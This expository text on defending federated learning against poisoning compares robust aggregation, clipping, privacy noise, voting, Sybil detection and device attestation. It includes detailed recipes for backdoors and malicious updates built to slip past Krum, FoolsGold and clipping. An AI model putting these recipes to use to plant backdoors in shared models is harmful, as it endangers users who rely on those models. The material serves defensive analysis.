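Suppose the hemlock detector is the linear classifier described earlier, which warns the user if a weighted total is above 0. It has a million parameters. Honest updates scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each parameter, so a typical honest update is a distance of 1 from the average. One of the million inputs is 10 if the photograph contains a blue coin and 0 otherwise, and no honest user has photographed a blue coin.

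The attacker controls five phones in a cohort of 100. The phones train honestly, average their five updates, lower the coin's parameter by 0.5 and each send the result. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 2. The squared distance between the malicious update and an honest one is about 1.45: 1 for the honest update's noise, 0.2 for the noise left after averaging five updates, and 0.25 for the change to the coin's parameter. Krum picks the malicious update because it is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another.

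After one round, the total for any photograph with a blue coin has fallen by 5, so a hemlock photograph with the coin that scored 0.8 no longer triggers a warning. Yet the bias is only about 0.67, the square root of 0.2 + 0.25. It would have been about 1 if Krum had picked a typical honest update, so the attack made the aggregate more accurate by the measure the theorems use.

Updates from honest phones won't repair the damage, because the gradient for the coin's parameter is proportional to the coin input, which is 0 in all their photographs.

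The median and the trimmed mean would stop this version, because every honest phone sends 0 for the coin's parameter. But neural networks rarely have a parameter that is used for only one object. Suppose instead that a coin changes all million inputs by 0.01 each, some up and some down. Ten attackers in a cohort of 100 can shift the median by about 0.14 standard deviations in every parameter. If they choose the direction of each shift to match the coin's pattern, the total for photographs with a coin falls by 1.4 in one round, while the total for a photograph that doesn't resemble the pattern changes by about 0.0014.

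Rare inputs are vulnerable even without a trigger. Suppose one plant photograph in 10,000 shows hemlock and each phone trains on 20 photographs. In about 83% of rounds, none of the 95 honest phones has a picture of hemlock. The five malicious phones can each supply 20 hemlock photographs labelled harmless, so the attacker controls almost all of the hemlock data with only 5% of the cohort. A robust rule may also discard the update from the only honest phone that has a hemlock photograph.

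### One client against Krum and the median

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tested targeted poisoning with a single malicious client in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. In the main experiments, ten clients with similar data trained a small neural network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes and shoes. The attacker wanted the shared model to classify one particular sandal as a sneaker and to stay accurate otherwise.

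Under plain averaging, the attacker trained its copy on the wrong label and multiplied the update by ten to cancel the averaging. After three rounds, the shared model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence. A server could have caught this attack, because the malicious client's own model did much worse than the shared one on validation data. So in a second version, the attacker alternated between steps that pushed towards the wrong label and steps that kept the update accurate on ordinary pictures and close to the previous round's average honest update. This version got past both an accuracy check and a distance check in almost all rounds.

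Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the model misclassified the sandal while staying accurate on the test set. The attacker multiplied its malicious steps by only two, since Krum doesn't dilute the update it picks. Against the median, the attacker used the simpler attack, with no multiplication. In 11 of 14 rounds, the model classified the sandal as a sneaker with confidence close to 0.9.

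The median's proven κ for one attacker among ten clients is 5.06. The bound with this κ holds for any ten updates, so it held throughout the attack. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the attacker's goal. The defences are designed to prevent training from ending in a bad model, whereas this attacker wants a good model with one exception.

Getting one picture of a sandal misclassified is a narrow success, and cruder methods failed to do even that. When the malicious client added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture to its training data and sent an ordinary update, plain averaging diluted the effect away.

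In *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, from the same period, the attacker instead enlarges its entire update so that it replaces the shared model. According to Bhagoji and colleagues, this doesn't work until the model is close to convergence. This protects a model early in training, but one already in service and still learning has probably passed that point.

### A backdoor in an aircraft-engine model

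*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) simulates four aircraft operators that train a shared model on a public NASA dataset of simulated engines. Each operator has data from 50 engines, and two of the four have engines with a second type of fault. The model estimates how many cycles an engine has left and classifies it as close to failure or not.

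One operator is malicious. In 30% of its training records, it replaces the last reading of a temperature sensor with a value 3.5 standard deviations below the mean and labels the engine healthy. It then trains normally and sends the resulting update without enlarging it. To measure attack success, the researchers inserted the same low reading into test records from engines close to failure and counted how many the model classified as healthy.

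The table gives averages over five runs. The F1 score combines missed faults and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The error is how far off the estimates of remaining life typically are on ordinary records.

| Rule | Attack success | F1, ordinary records | F1, with cold reading | Error without attack | Error with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 94.9% | 0.891 | 0.093 | 16.59 cycles | 16.86 cycles |
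| Trimmed mean or median | 49.8% | 0.891 | 0.623 | 16.72 | 17.35 |
| Krum | 6.4% | 0.822 | 0.802 | 18.65 | 19.61 |

Under plain averaging, an operator checking only ordinary records would have seen an F1 score as good as an honest model's and an error within the usual variation between runs. But the model missed almost every failing engine that had the cold reading.

The trimmed mean and the median are the same calculation for four clients, so they share a row. The trimmed mean has a proven κ of 4.5 when one of the four clients is malicious, but the backdoor still succeeded about half the time. Krum did best, although its original theorem does not apply here because it requires at least five clients to tolerate one attacker.

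Without any attack, Krum's error was about two cycles higher than that of plain averaging. Operators that trained alone had an average error of 17.92 cycles, so an honest federation that used Krum did no better than operators training alone.

The four other attacks were untargeted: flipped fault labels, updates multiplied by −10, updates multiplied by −2, and two operators both multiplying their updates by −10. Against the two operators, Krum's error was about 24 cycles, while the other rules failed, with an error of 84. Krum's results varied widely between runs, and its theoretical guarantee doesn't cover two attackers among four clients.

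The ranking of the rules on the backdoor stayed the same when Mitra and colleagues changed the setting, but the success rates moved a lot:

| Setting | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four operators | 94.9% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 6.4% |
| Six operators | 45.8% | 18.2% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| Four operators, engines in six operating conditions | 99.9% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 16.1% |

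They also let each operator keep its own final layers and share only the rest of the network. This suits operators with different engines, but it was not a reliable defence, because the backdoor was in the shared layers. Attack success on the honest operators averaged 63% and ranged from 14% to 100% across runs. Using Krum on the shared layers as well reduced attack success to 2.8% but added about 1.8 cycles of error.

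Two features of the experiment limit what an operator can conclude from it. The researchers picked each run's best round by its score on the test data, and runs with an early best round tended to show lower attack success. They also did not check whether a real sensor could produce the cold reading.

Mitra and colleagues say the most important caveat on their robustness results is that the attacker did not adapt to the defence. They claim no robustness against an adaptive attacker, and cite an attack that poisons only a few layers and gets past Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean.

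### An attacker who trains to be selected

Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Bypassing Krum*, built an attack for a server that the attacker knows uses Krum or Multi-Krum. The attacker can't see honest updates, so it estimates what they look like. In each round it does the following:

1. It trains six clean models on its own data, with different learning rates and numbers of passes, to see how honest updates scatter.
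2. It trains a malicious model on a mixture of clean pictures and pictures with a trigger and the attacker's chosen label.
3. It continues training with extra penalties for an unusual length and for distance from the nearest clean updates, which stands in for the Krum score.
4. If the result is still too far from the clean update with the best score, it moves it closer. It then rescales the update to a typical length.

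The simulated fleet had 100 clients, and the server sampled ten per round. Three of the ten were malicious, the most that Krum's theorem allows. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 after 100 rounds. In Constrain-and-Scale, the method from *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, the attacker limits the length and direction of its update to avoid detection.

| Attack | Plain average | Krum | Multi-Krum |
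|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged backdoor update | 98.5% | 7.9% | 5.4% |
| Constrain-and-Scale | 100% | 76.0% | 99.5% |
| Trained for selection | 95.6% | 100% | 99.7% |

A company that tested Krum only against the enlarged update would conclude that it works, but Krum failed completely against the same number of attackers when they had planned for it.

Krum selected a malicious update in 29 of the 100 rounds, and chance alone would give about 30 with three malicious clients in ten, so the attacker only had to keep Krum from distinguishing its updates from honest ones. The backdoor survived the rounds in which Krum chose honest updates. Its success rate after 100 rounds was still 98.2% with one malicious client per round, and 97.7% when three attacked a trimmed mean, a rule the attack was not designed for.

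The final model under Krum was 91.8% accurate on ordinary pictures, so it didn't look damaged. During training, accuracy fell below 75% in a few rounds, which an operator might have noticed. Subramanian and colleagues say the attack may weaken if the attacker's data differ from everyone else's, or if honest updates are very similar. With the most varied data they tried, the attack still succeeded 98.2% of the time. They report one figure per setting and no variation across repeated runs, so the small differences between settings may be noise.

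### More attackers, or a divided trigger

Some attackers split a trigger among several clients, each of which trains on one piece. Many researchers have regarded this as a stronger and stealthier backdoor. In *SoK* (systematisation of knowledge), Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed 19 studies of backdoors that involve several clients and found that none compared a split trigger with the same number of attackers using the whole trigger. They then made that comparison in 875 training runs.

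Adding attackers raised attack success by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. When the researchers tuned both attacks equally, splitting the trigger changed success by −16.5 to +18.5 points, and it helped most when the pieces were in the corners of the picture. In one setting, a single attacker who sent four poisoned updates came within 6.1 points of four attackers who sent one each. This gives a malicious hospital, which can attack in every round, an advantage over a single phone in a large fleet.

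Splitting the trigger did change what the model learned. Models trained on the pieces typically responded to the most effective piece 86% as often as to the whole trigger, compared with 19% for models trained on the whole trigger. One attack can therefore leave several working triggers.

Lian and colleagues also tested defences on CIFAR-10, with four malicious clients in a fleet of 100 and ten clients sampled per round:

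| Defence | Attack success, whole trigger | Attack success, split trigger | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 84.5% |
| FLAME (groups updates, limits their length, adds noise) | 27.7% | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| FLTrust (compares updates with one from trusted data) | 20.6% | 6.6% | 86.5% |
| Length limit with a little noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 86.6% |

Limiting the length of updates and adding a little noise lowered accuracy by less than one point but barely protected the model. FLAME lowered accuracy by about five points more. The attackers in these runs didn't adapt to the defences, so Multi-Krum's 9.4% is comparable to the 5.4% for the enlarged update in the study by Subramanian and colleagues, not to the 99.7%.

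Twelve of the 19 studies did not measure whether the backdoor lasted after the attackers left. One of the other seven tested an attack called FCBA, which still had success rates of 57.8% to 99.5%, depending on the dataset, after 120 rounds of honest training. Removing a malicious client from a model that keeps learning may therefore not remove the backdoor it planted.

### What the plant company can claim

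If the company knows how much a shift in the parameters can change the output, as it does for the linear classifier, it can turn a limit on bias into a limit on behaviour. The earlier hemlock photograph has a total of 0.8 and a length of 10, so the warning is certain to survive the seven rounds between releases only if the bias in each round stays below 0.8 / (10 × 7), or about 0.011.

With an honest variance of 1, as in the blue-coin example, this requires a κ of about 0.00013. No rule can have a κ below 0.0102 when one phone in a cohort of 100 is malicious, and that is 78 times as high. So no aggregation rule can guarantee this warning through its κ alone, even against one phone. For a neural network, the company would first need a limit on how strongly each parameter affects the output, which is harder to obtain.

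A theorem about aggregation can therefore support a claim such as "In any round with at most ten malicious phones in 100, the aggregate is within a distance of 0.92 of the honest average," but not the part of the company's top claim that limits errors on 30 poisonous plants. The 0.92 figure is for the trimmed mean, with a κ of 0.84 and a variance of 1.

Experiments can support a narrower claim about hemlock if the testers know the aggregation rule and design their attacks for it. Suppose they control nine phones in every cohort, and none of their 30 independent attempts gets the model to label more than 5% of hemlock photographs harmless. The company can say with 95% confidence that such an attempt succeeds less than 10% of the time. This figure holds only for attackers no more skilled than the testers and for the triggers they tried. It is also far from the 1% a year in the top claim, so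 the company needs evidence from outside the aggregation rule.

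## Capping each client's influence: clipping, noise and voting

The guarantees described so far weaken as honest clients differ more. A server can instead limit any one client's influence on the result, whatever the other clients send. The resulting guarantee depends on the number of attackers and on the server applying the limit, but not on any assumption about honest clients' data.

### Norm clipping

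The simplest way to cap a client's influence is to limit the length, or norm, of its update. The server chooses a threshold τ, scales any longer update down to length τ, and averages the results. Centred clipping limits each update's distance from the previous aggregate instead of its distance from zero. In the film model with τ = 0.25, the server clips the forged update from −51.80 to −0.25. The average is then 0.155, compared with 0.20 for the honest clients.

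If m of the n clients in a cohort are malicious, the aggregate is at most 2mτ/n from the average of the honest clipped updates. The malicious updates add at most mτ/n, and including them in the average shrinks the honest contribution by at most the same amount. Honest updates in the blue-coin example typically had length 1. With τ = 1 and ten malicious phones in 100, the limit is 0.2, compared with 0.92 for the trimmed mean.

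Clipping can also preserve accuracy. On CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues list 86.6% accuracy for both clipping and plain averaging. They mark clipping's theoretical robustness as "not established". The limit of 2mτ/n applies to a single round and doesn't determine the final model.

In the blue-coin example, five malicious phones can put their whole permitted length into the coin's parameter. With τ = 1, they lower the parameter by 0.05 each round, which lowers the total for a photograph with a coin by 0.5. The total started at 0.8, so the hemlock warning disappears after two rounds.

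The company could prevent this by clipping harder. By the earlier calculation, five malicious phones in every round can't remove the warning in the seven rounds between releases if τ is below about 0.11. No rule could guarantee this through κ alone. But clipping this hard would shrink honest updates to about a ninth of their length, so the app would learn much more slowly. Multiplying the aggregate by nine would restore the speed, but it would also multiply the attackers' shift by nine.

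In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) tested clipping against targeted attacks on common and rare inputs. They trained one model on handwritten digits, with 30 clients per round, and another on CIFAR-10, with 40 per round. The attacker controlled one client in the cohort. Without clipping, the attacker could plant a backdoor in a single round by enlarging its update. Clipping prevented this, even when the attacker trained within the limit, altered only parameters that honest clients rarely change, or simulated future rounds to make the backdoor last.

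Clipping also worked against an attacker who took part in every round and targeted common inputs, for example by trying to make the model read sevens as ones, and it barely reduced ordinary accuracy. It was much less effective when the attacker targeted rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style. Lycklama and colleagues attribute this to the need for models to memorise rare examples. A model that can learn unusual cases from a few clients can be taught false ones if those clients are malicious.

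### Adding noise

A clipped update still moves the model by a definite amount. If the server adds random noise of a similar size, it becomes hard to tell from the final model whether a particular client took part. This is client-level differential privacy. In each round, the server computes

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + (1/n) (Σ clip(Δᵢ, τ) + noise)

where the noise in each parameter comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation στ. A larger σ gives more privacy and usually a less accurate model.

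Two numbers, ε and δ, describe the protection. Let p₀ be the probability of some outcome when a client is absent, and p₁ the probability of the same outcome when it is present. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private at client level if, for every possible outcome,

p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₀ + δ

The inequality also holds with p₀ and p₁ exchanged. The outcome could be "the new model labels more than 5% of hemlock photographs harmless". Because the inequality covers any update the client might send, it limits poisoning as well as protecting privacy. For k malicious clients, applying it k times gives the group-privacy bound, which Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, use to analyse poisoning:

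pₖ ≤ e^(kε) × p₀ + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Suppose ε = 1, δ is one in a million, and the bad outcome has a 0.1% chance without an attack.

| Malicious clients, k | Factor e^(kε) | Term from δ | Upper limit on the chance of the bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0001% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.0086% | 14.8% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 1.28% | No useful limit |

With seven malicious clients, the formula gives a value above 100%. With ten, the δ term alone exceeds the 1% limit in the plant company's top claim, even if the bad outcome would never happen without an attack.

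The company has to cover 5,000 phones, so to keep the factor at 10 or less it would need an ε of at most 0.00046, which would take very heavy noise. Every round in which phones take part also adds to the privacy loss, so a claim about a year needs an ε that covers the whole year of training.

Xie and colleagues report that Siri and Gboard use differentially private federated learning. Operators choose ε to protect individuals' privacy, and a value that seems acceptable for that may guarantee little against poisoning. At ε = 8, for example, the guarantee allows even one malicious client to multiply the probability of a bad outcome by almost 3,000.

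The same inequality can certify a single prediction. Let A be the model's average confidence in its top label and B its average confidence in the runner-up, over the many models that noisy training could produce. If δ is negligible, the top label stays the same for any k below

ln(A/B) / (2ε)

With A = 0.90, B = 0.05 and ε = 1, the limit is 1.4, so the prediction can withstand one malicious client. With ε = 0.1 and the same confidences, it can withstand 14. But the extra noise used to lower ε tends to bring A and B closer together, and Xie and colleagues found that stronger privacy does not always certify more predictions. The certificate also describes an average over possible training runs, but the company releases the model from only one.

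In one sense, stronger privacy always makes a given attack harder. Suppose an attacker wants to reduce a loss that falls as more inputs with the trigger get its chosen label. Cutting that loss to a tenth takes at least three clients at ε = 1 and at least 24 at ε = 0.1.

### Noise hides attackers from distance-based rules

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) showed in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* why it is difficult to combine privacy noise with a robust rule such as Krum when clients don't trust the server with their data. Each client has to add noise before sending its gradient, so the rule receives only noisy vectors.

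The noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of

2G √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (bε)

where G is the greatest permitted gradient length, b is the batch size, and ε and δ apply to a single step. Over d parameters, the noise has a typical length √d times as large. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 25.6 million parameters. With a batch of 50, ε = 0.5 and δ of one in a million, the noise is about 2,100 times as long as the longest permitted gradient. This breaks the variance-to-norm condition, on which the older robustness proofs rely.

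Guerraoui and colleagues conclude that the batch size must grow with √d, which for ResNet-50 means more than 5,000 examples per client at each step. That figure leaves out constants. For minimum-diameter averaging, the least demanding rule they consider, their inequality with the same ε and δ and a batch size of 5,000 holds only if the attacker fraction is at most 1.6%.

They also trained a classifier with only 69 parameters to recognise phishing websites, using 11 clients, five of them malicious. With a batch size of 50, the model could withstand either the noise or the attacks, but the two together noticeably damaged training. The model needed a batch size of 500 to withstand both, whereas ten was enough without noise or attacks.

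A trusted server could run the robust rule first and add noise to its output. The amount of noise would then depend on how far one client can move that output. Under a clipped average, replacing one client's update moves the output by at most 2τ/n. Under Krum, a single client can change which update the server picks, so the output can move by up to 2τ. The server might therefore need n times as much noise with Krum as with a clipped average.

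### Training many models and taking a vote

Voting limits a client's influence by keeping it out of most of the training. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) proposed training many separate models on random subsets of clients and giving each input the label that most models choose. A malicious client can corrupt the models it helps train in any way but has no effect on the others.

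*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a later version, makes the calculation easier. The server assigns each client to one of N groups by hashing its permanent user ID, and each group trains its own model. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so at worst it moves one vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two.

Suppose 500 groups vote 400 to 100 that a photograph shows hemlock. If 150 malicious clients each switch one vote, the result is a 250 to 250 tie. The vote tolerates 150 malicious clients if the fixed tie-breaking rule picks hemlock, and 149 otherwise.

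The plant app has 5,000 malicious phones, about 33 times as many. With 200 phones in each group, an average group would include ten of them, and hardly any group would have none. Even a unanimous vote of 500 groups tolerates only 250. More groups would help with the count, but each would have less data:

| Groups | Phones per group | Most malicious phones a unanimous vote tolerates | Photographs per group | Groups with no hemlock photograph |
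|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 250 | 4,000 | 67% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 200 | 98% |

The last two columns assume, as before, that each phone has 20 photographs and that one photograph in 10,000 shows hemlock. To tolerate 5,000 malicious phones, the company would need 10,000 models, each trained on 200 photographs to recognise 2,000 species, and all of them would have to agree. In general, if every group has g clients, a vote can't certify an attacker fraction above 1/(2g). Certifying 5% therefore requires groups of at most ten clients.

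The published results come from easier problems. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the vote labels correctly and whose label no attack by the stated number of clients can change. Both papers used MNIST digits spread over 1,000 clients:

| Method | Malicious clients | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 random subsets of ten clients | 20 | 88% |
| 500 random subsets of ten clients | 61 | 0% |
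| 500 separate groups, about two clients each | 100 | 81% |
| One model, plain averaging | 1 | 0% |

The first method reaches zero at 61 partly because its 500 models cover only a sample of the possible subsets, so the server has to allow for sampling error. A group of two clients has about 120 examples of digits, enough to learn something about the ten digits but not about 2,000 plants.

The loss of accuracy is larger for photographs. On CIFAR10, Shejwalkar and colleagues list 74.2% for a voting ensemble, 12.4 points below plain averaging, and 64.1% for CRFL, which clips the shared model's parameters and adds noise to them. CRFL's certificate also assumes a limit on how much malicious clients change their data. When Cao and colleagues removed that assumption, CRFL's certified accuracy fell to zero with one malicious client.

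Voting doesn't have to add any training work for clients, since each phone works for only one group. But someone has to store and run every group's model. If the plant model takes up 10 megabytes, 500 of them take up 5 gigabytes, which is a lot for a phone app. The proof also requires training to be repeatable, with fixed random choices. This is difficult when phones drop out because their owners unplug them.

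The method suits small federations better in some ways. If ten hospitals each train their own model and vote nine to one, three malicious hospitals could not change the result, nor could four if the tie-break favours it. But each model learns from only one hospital's patients, which removes much of the reason to federate. Even without an attack, hospitals that never see a rare disease would outvote the specialist centre that does.

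### When the server can't see individual updates

Clipping and most robust rules require the server to inspect each update, which can reveal something about the client's data. With secure aggregation, the server can recover only the sum of the updates. For example, two clients can agree on a random number r, and one sends 0.20 + r while the other sends 0.18 − r. Each value looks random, but they add up to 0.38. Practical protocols do this among many clients and still work when some drop out.

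The server then can't sort values for a median, compute distances for Krum or find an outlying direction. In principle, the clients and server could run these rules under encryption, but Lycklama and colleagues consider the overhead of general-purpose methods prohibitively high. Voting still works, because the server needs only each group's sum and can run secure aggregation separately for each group. This hides each member's update much better in a group of 200 than in a group of two.

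Clipping is harder. The server can ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client will ignore the request. RoFL solves this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client convince the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The process has four steps:

1. Each client sends its masked update with a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the values without disclosing them.
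2. It attaches range proofs, which show that the committed values lie within the permitted limits.
3. The server checks the proofs and rejects any update that fails.
4. The server adds up the remaining updates and recovers only their sum.

RoFL can limit the length of the whole update or the largest change to any one parameter. The main difficulty is checking millions of parameters for every client. Lycklama and colleagues use proofs whose size grows only logarithmically with the number of values, and reduce the number of checks. They report that the system can handle models as large as those in real federated deployments.

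In the blue-coin example, honest phones change each parameter by about 0.001, so a limit of 0.005 per parameter would stop attackers from making one large change to the coin's parameter. That limit wouldn't stop a version in which the coin slightly changes all million inputs, because attackers can spread the same effect over all the parameters. A limit of 1 on the update's length restricts both versions equally, to a fall of 0.5 per round with five malicious phones. A range proof can't show that the client trained honestly, so an attacker who stays within the limit passes every check.

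Trusted hardware is another option. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner can't read, and can give outsiders cryptographic evidence of which program is running. Clients could encrypt their updates so that only this program can decrypt them. The program could then apply any rule, including Krum or a trimmed mean, and release only the aggregate. Clients would have to trust the hardware's maker and the isolation itself, but the company would have direct evidence that the server runs the rule the proof covers, which is one premise of its argument.

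## Limiting the attacker's share: identity, Sybil resistance and attestation

Robust aggregation, clipping and voting each protect a model against some number of malicious clients, but the operator cannot determine how many there are from these defenses or from the clients' updates. The plant company's top claim depends on an attacker controlling at most 5,000 of its 100,000 registered phones, so the company needs evidence for that figure from outside the training process.

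An attacker can reach 5,000 phones by breaking into real users' phones or registering phones that don't exist. Registering fake phones is usually much cheaper.

### Why one attacker can pose as many clients

The standard result on Sybil attacks comes from research on peer-to-peer networks, which guard against faulty members by giving the same task to several of them. This protection fails if one machine secretly poses as several members. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under the unrealistic assumptions that members have roughly equal resources and coordinate with one another.

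A puzzle test shows where those assumptions come from. Suppose a network admits every identity that solves a puzzle, and an ordinary phone needs a minute to solve one. A computer 1,000 times as fast can gain 1,000 identities in that minute. If applicants don't all have to solve their puzzles during the same minute, even the phone can collect 60 identities an hour. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help for long, because an attacker with enough identities can vouch for more.

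Federated learning has a central server, so Douceur's result doesn't rule out a solution, but the operator still has to certify identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority must give each entity exactly one identity, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check, and must also find and revoke stolen identities. App-store accounts fall well short of that standard, since one person can open several. At five minutes per user, checking all 100,000 users of the plant app would take more than 8,000 hours.

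The company could check a random sample instead. If it contacted 300 registered users and confirmed that all of them were real and separate people, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of registrations were fake. But if ten of the 300 didn't reply, the company would have to allow for all ten being fake, and the upper limit would rise to about 5.6%, above the 5% in its claim. The check would also miss real users whose phones an attacker had taken over.

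### Looking for updates that are too alike

FoolsGold, a defence from *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), tries to recognise Sybils by their behaviour. It assumes that fake clients working towards one goal send more similar updates than honest clients with different data. The server adds up each client's updates over the rounds and compares the totals in pairs, using the cosine similarity

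cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The server then gives less weight to clients whose vectors closely resemble another client's.

In a simplified version, a client's weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client. Suppose two honest phones send (3, 1) and (1, 3), and three fake ones all send (−2, −2). The plain average is (−0.4, −0.4), so the model moves the wrong way. The honest phones have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, so each gets a weight of 0.4. The fake phones send identical updates, so each gets a weight of 0. The weighted average is (2, 2), the same as the average of the two honest updates.

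Here the fake phones outnumber the honest ones, which would defeat Krum or a median. According to *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, FoolsGold can still work and doesn't need to know the number of Sybils in advance.

FoolsGold can wrongly penalize honest clients that send similar updates. If the two honest phones belong to visitors to the same botanical garden and send (3, 1) and (3, 1.1), their similarity is above 0.999 and the simplified rule ignores them both. The full algorithm includes a correction for honest clients that resemble Sybils, but it still depends on honest clients being different. This complicates the company's argument, because robust rules such as the trimmed mean work best when honest updates are similar. Evidence of that similarity would support using a trimmed mean but weaken the case for FoolsGold.

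FoolsGold did poorly in a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. Under data poisoning on MNIST digits, it reduced the attacks' average success rate from 77% to 48%, but the model's average accuracy was only 50%, compared with 90% under plain averaging. Accuracy was lowest, at 25%, when clients' data differed, the situation FoolsGold was designed for. On CIFAR-10 it failed to run, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to settings that don't adapt to the dataset.

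Sybils can also try to look different from one another. Suppose each adds its own random vector, three times as long as the malicious part of its update. The cosine similarity between any two updates then falls from 1 to about 0.1. Averaging the updates from 100 such Sybils leaves the malicious part unchanged but reduces the noise to about 0.3 times the length of that part.

If the Sybils draw new noise in every round, the cosine similarity of their totals rises again, to about 0.91 after 90 rounds. A phone in the plant app takes part about once in 1,000 days, so the company would never collect that much history. Clipping would be more useful here, because the noise makes each malicious update about 3.2 times as long. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* reports tests with Sybils that add noise, mix in honest data or hold back some of their poison, and FoolsGold did better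 than earlier defences in all of them.

The memory FoolsGold needs and the number of pairs it compares also grow quickly, and *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) criticises it for both. If the plant model is 10 megabytes, a full history for 100,000 phones would take a terabyte. The server also has to see individual updates, so it can't use ordinary secure aggregation.

### Fake clients and compromised clients

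A fake client has no real user and therefore no real data. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, showed that an attacker can do without the data. The attacker picks a bad model, called the base model, and every fake client sends

update = λ × (base model − current model)

where λ is a large number that makes up for the averaging. The attacker only needs the current model, which the server sends to every client in the cohort.

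In the film-rating model, w is 2 and the nine honest updates add up to 1.80. If the attacker wants w to be −3, one fake client with λ = 10 sends 10 × (−3 − 2) = −50. The average of the ten updates is −4.82, so w becomes −2.82. Clipping shortens the fake update, but the fake clients keep pushing towards the same base model in every round. Cao and Gong report that the attack significantly reduced accuracy even when classical robust rules and norm clipping were used.

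*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares fake clients with compromised ones, which are real clients that the attacker has taken over. It also tests a mixture, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their images and gives each fake client synthetic images. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR10, with about 1,000 real clients, 25 clients sampled per round and 10% of all clients malicious.

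| Rule | No attack | 112 fake clients | 5 compromised and 106 fake | 100 compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 76 | 49 | 33 | 33 |
| Clipping (τ = 0.5) | 79 | 53 | 45 | 42 |
| Trimmed mean | 84 | 44 | 28 | 28 |
| Multi-Krum | 83 | 82 | 36 | 34 |
| Assumed cost of the attack | | $112 | $500 | $10,000 |

Multi-Krum almost completely stopped the fakes that had no data. But five compromised clients made the other 106 nearly as harmful as 100 compromised clients. The variety of the synthetic pictures mattered, since Multi-Krum lost only 6.5 points when the fakes just reused copies of the stolen pictures.

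The median was much less vulnerable on the FEMNIST handwriting data, where 10% fake clients lowered its accuracy by only 2.5 points. However, the experiments overstate how well Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean work, because Mozaffari and colleagues told the server exactly how many malicious clients were in each round.

Mozaffari and colleagues also assume that an attacker can buy control of a hijacked device for $1 and that one device in 100 has the target app. To get 5,000 phones that already had the plant app, the attacker would have to buy 500,000 devices for $500,000. A mixed attack would need only 5,000 devices, costing $5,000. About 50 of them would already have the app and real photographs, and the attacker would install the app on the rest.

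### How a phone shows what it is running

Device attestation lets a server check that a message comes from a genuine phone running the genuine app. Android provides it through Key Attestation and the Play Integrity service, and Apple provides it through App Attest. The details differ, but the process is roughly as follows:

1. The company's server sends the app a challenge, which is a random number that the server will accept only once.
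2. The phone creates a pair of keys in protected hardware. The private key signs messages and never leaves that hardware. The public key lets anyone check the signatures.
3. The protected hardware or the manufacturer's server issues a certificate for the public key. The certificate includes the challenge and identifies the app. On Android, it can also record whether the phone started up with an unmodified operating system.
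4. The phone sends the server a chain of certificates. The holder of each certificate has signed the one before it, and the chain ends at a root certificate that the server already trusts, such as one that Google or Apple publishes.
5. The server checks every signature, the challenge and the app's identity, and rejects any chain that includes a revoked certificate.
6. In later rounds, the phone signs each update with its private key, and the server discards updates without a valid signature.

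With Play Integrity, Google's servers do much of the checking and return a verdict to the company.

The challenge stops an attacker from reusing an old certificate. The app's identity usually includes a fingerprint of the developer's signing key, so a modified copy of the app fails the check. A program that imitates 5,000 phones on one computer fails too, because it has no certificate from a genuine phone.

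Step 6 matters as much as the others because an attacker could register with the genuine app and then send forged updates from somewhere else if the server only checked the phone at registration. If the genuine app signs each update it computes, the attacker can still poison the data but can no longer choose the update freely. In the film-rating model, the attacker could not send the forged −50.

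### What attestation leaves open

Attestation covers the device and the software, but not the data. A user with a genuine phone can photograph hemlock and label it harmless, and the genuine app will compute and sign a harmful update.

An attacker can also buy or rent a device farm, a large collection of real phones that a few people or scripts operate. Every phone passes the check. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a cheap phone at about $25, so 5,000 would cost about $125,000, which is 25 times the price of the mixed attack above. Renting phones could cost less. Attestation might therefore make attacking the plant app too expensive for a prankster but not for a well-funded competitor.

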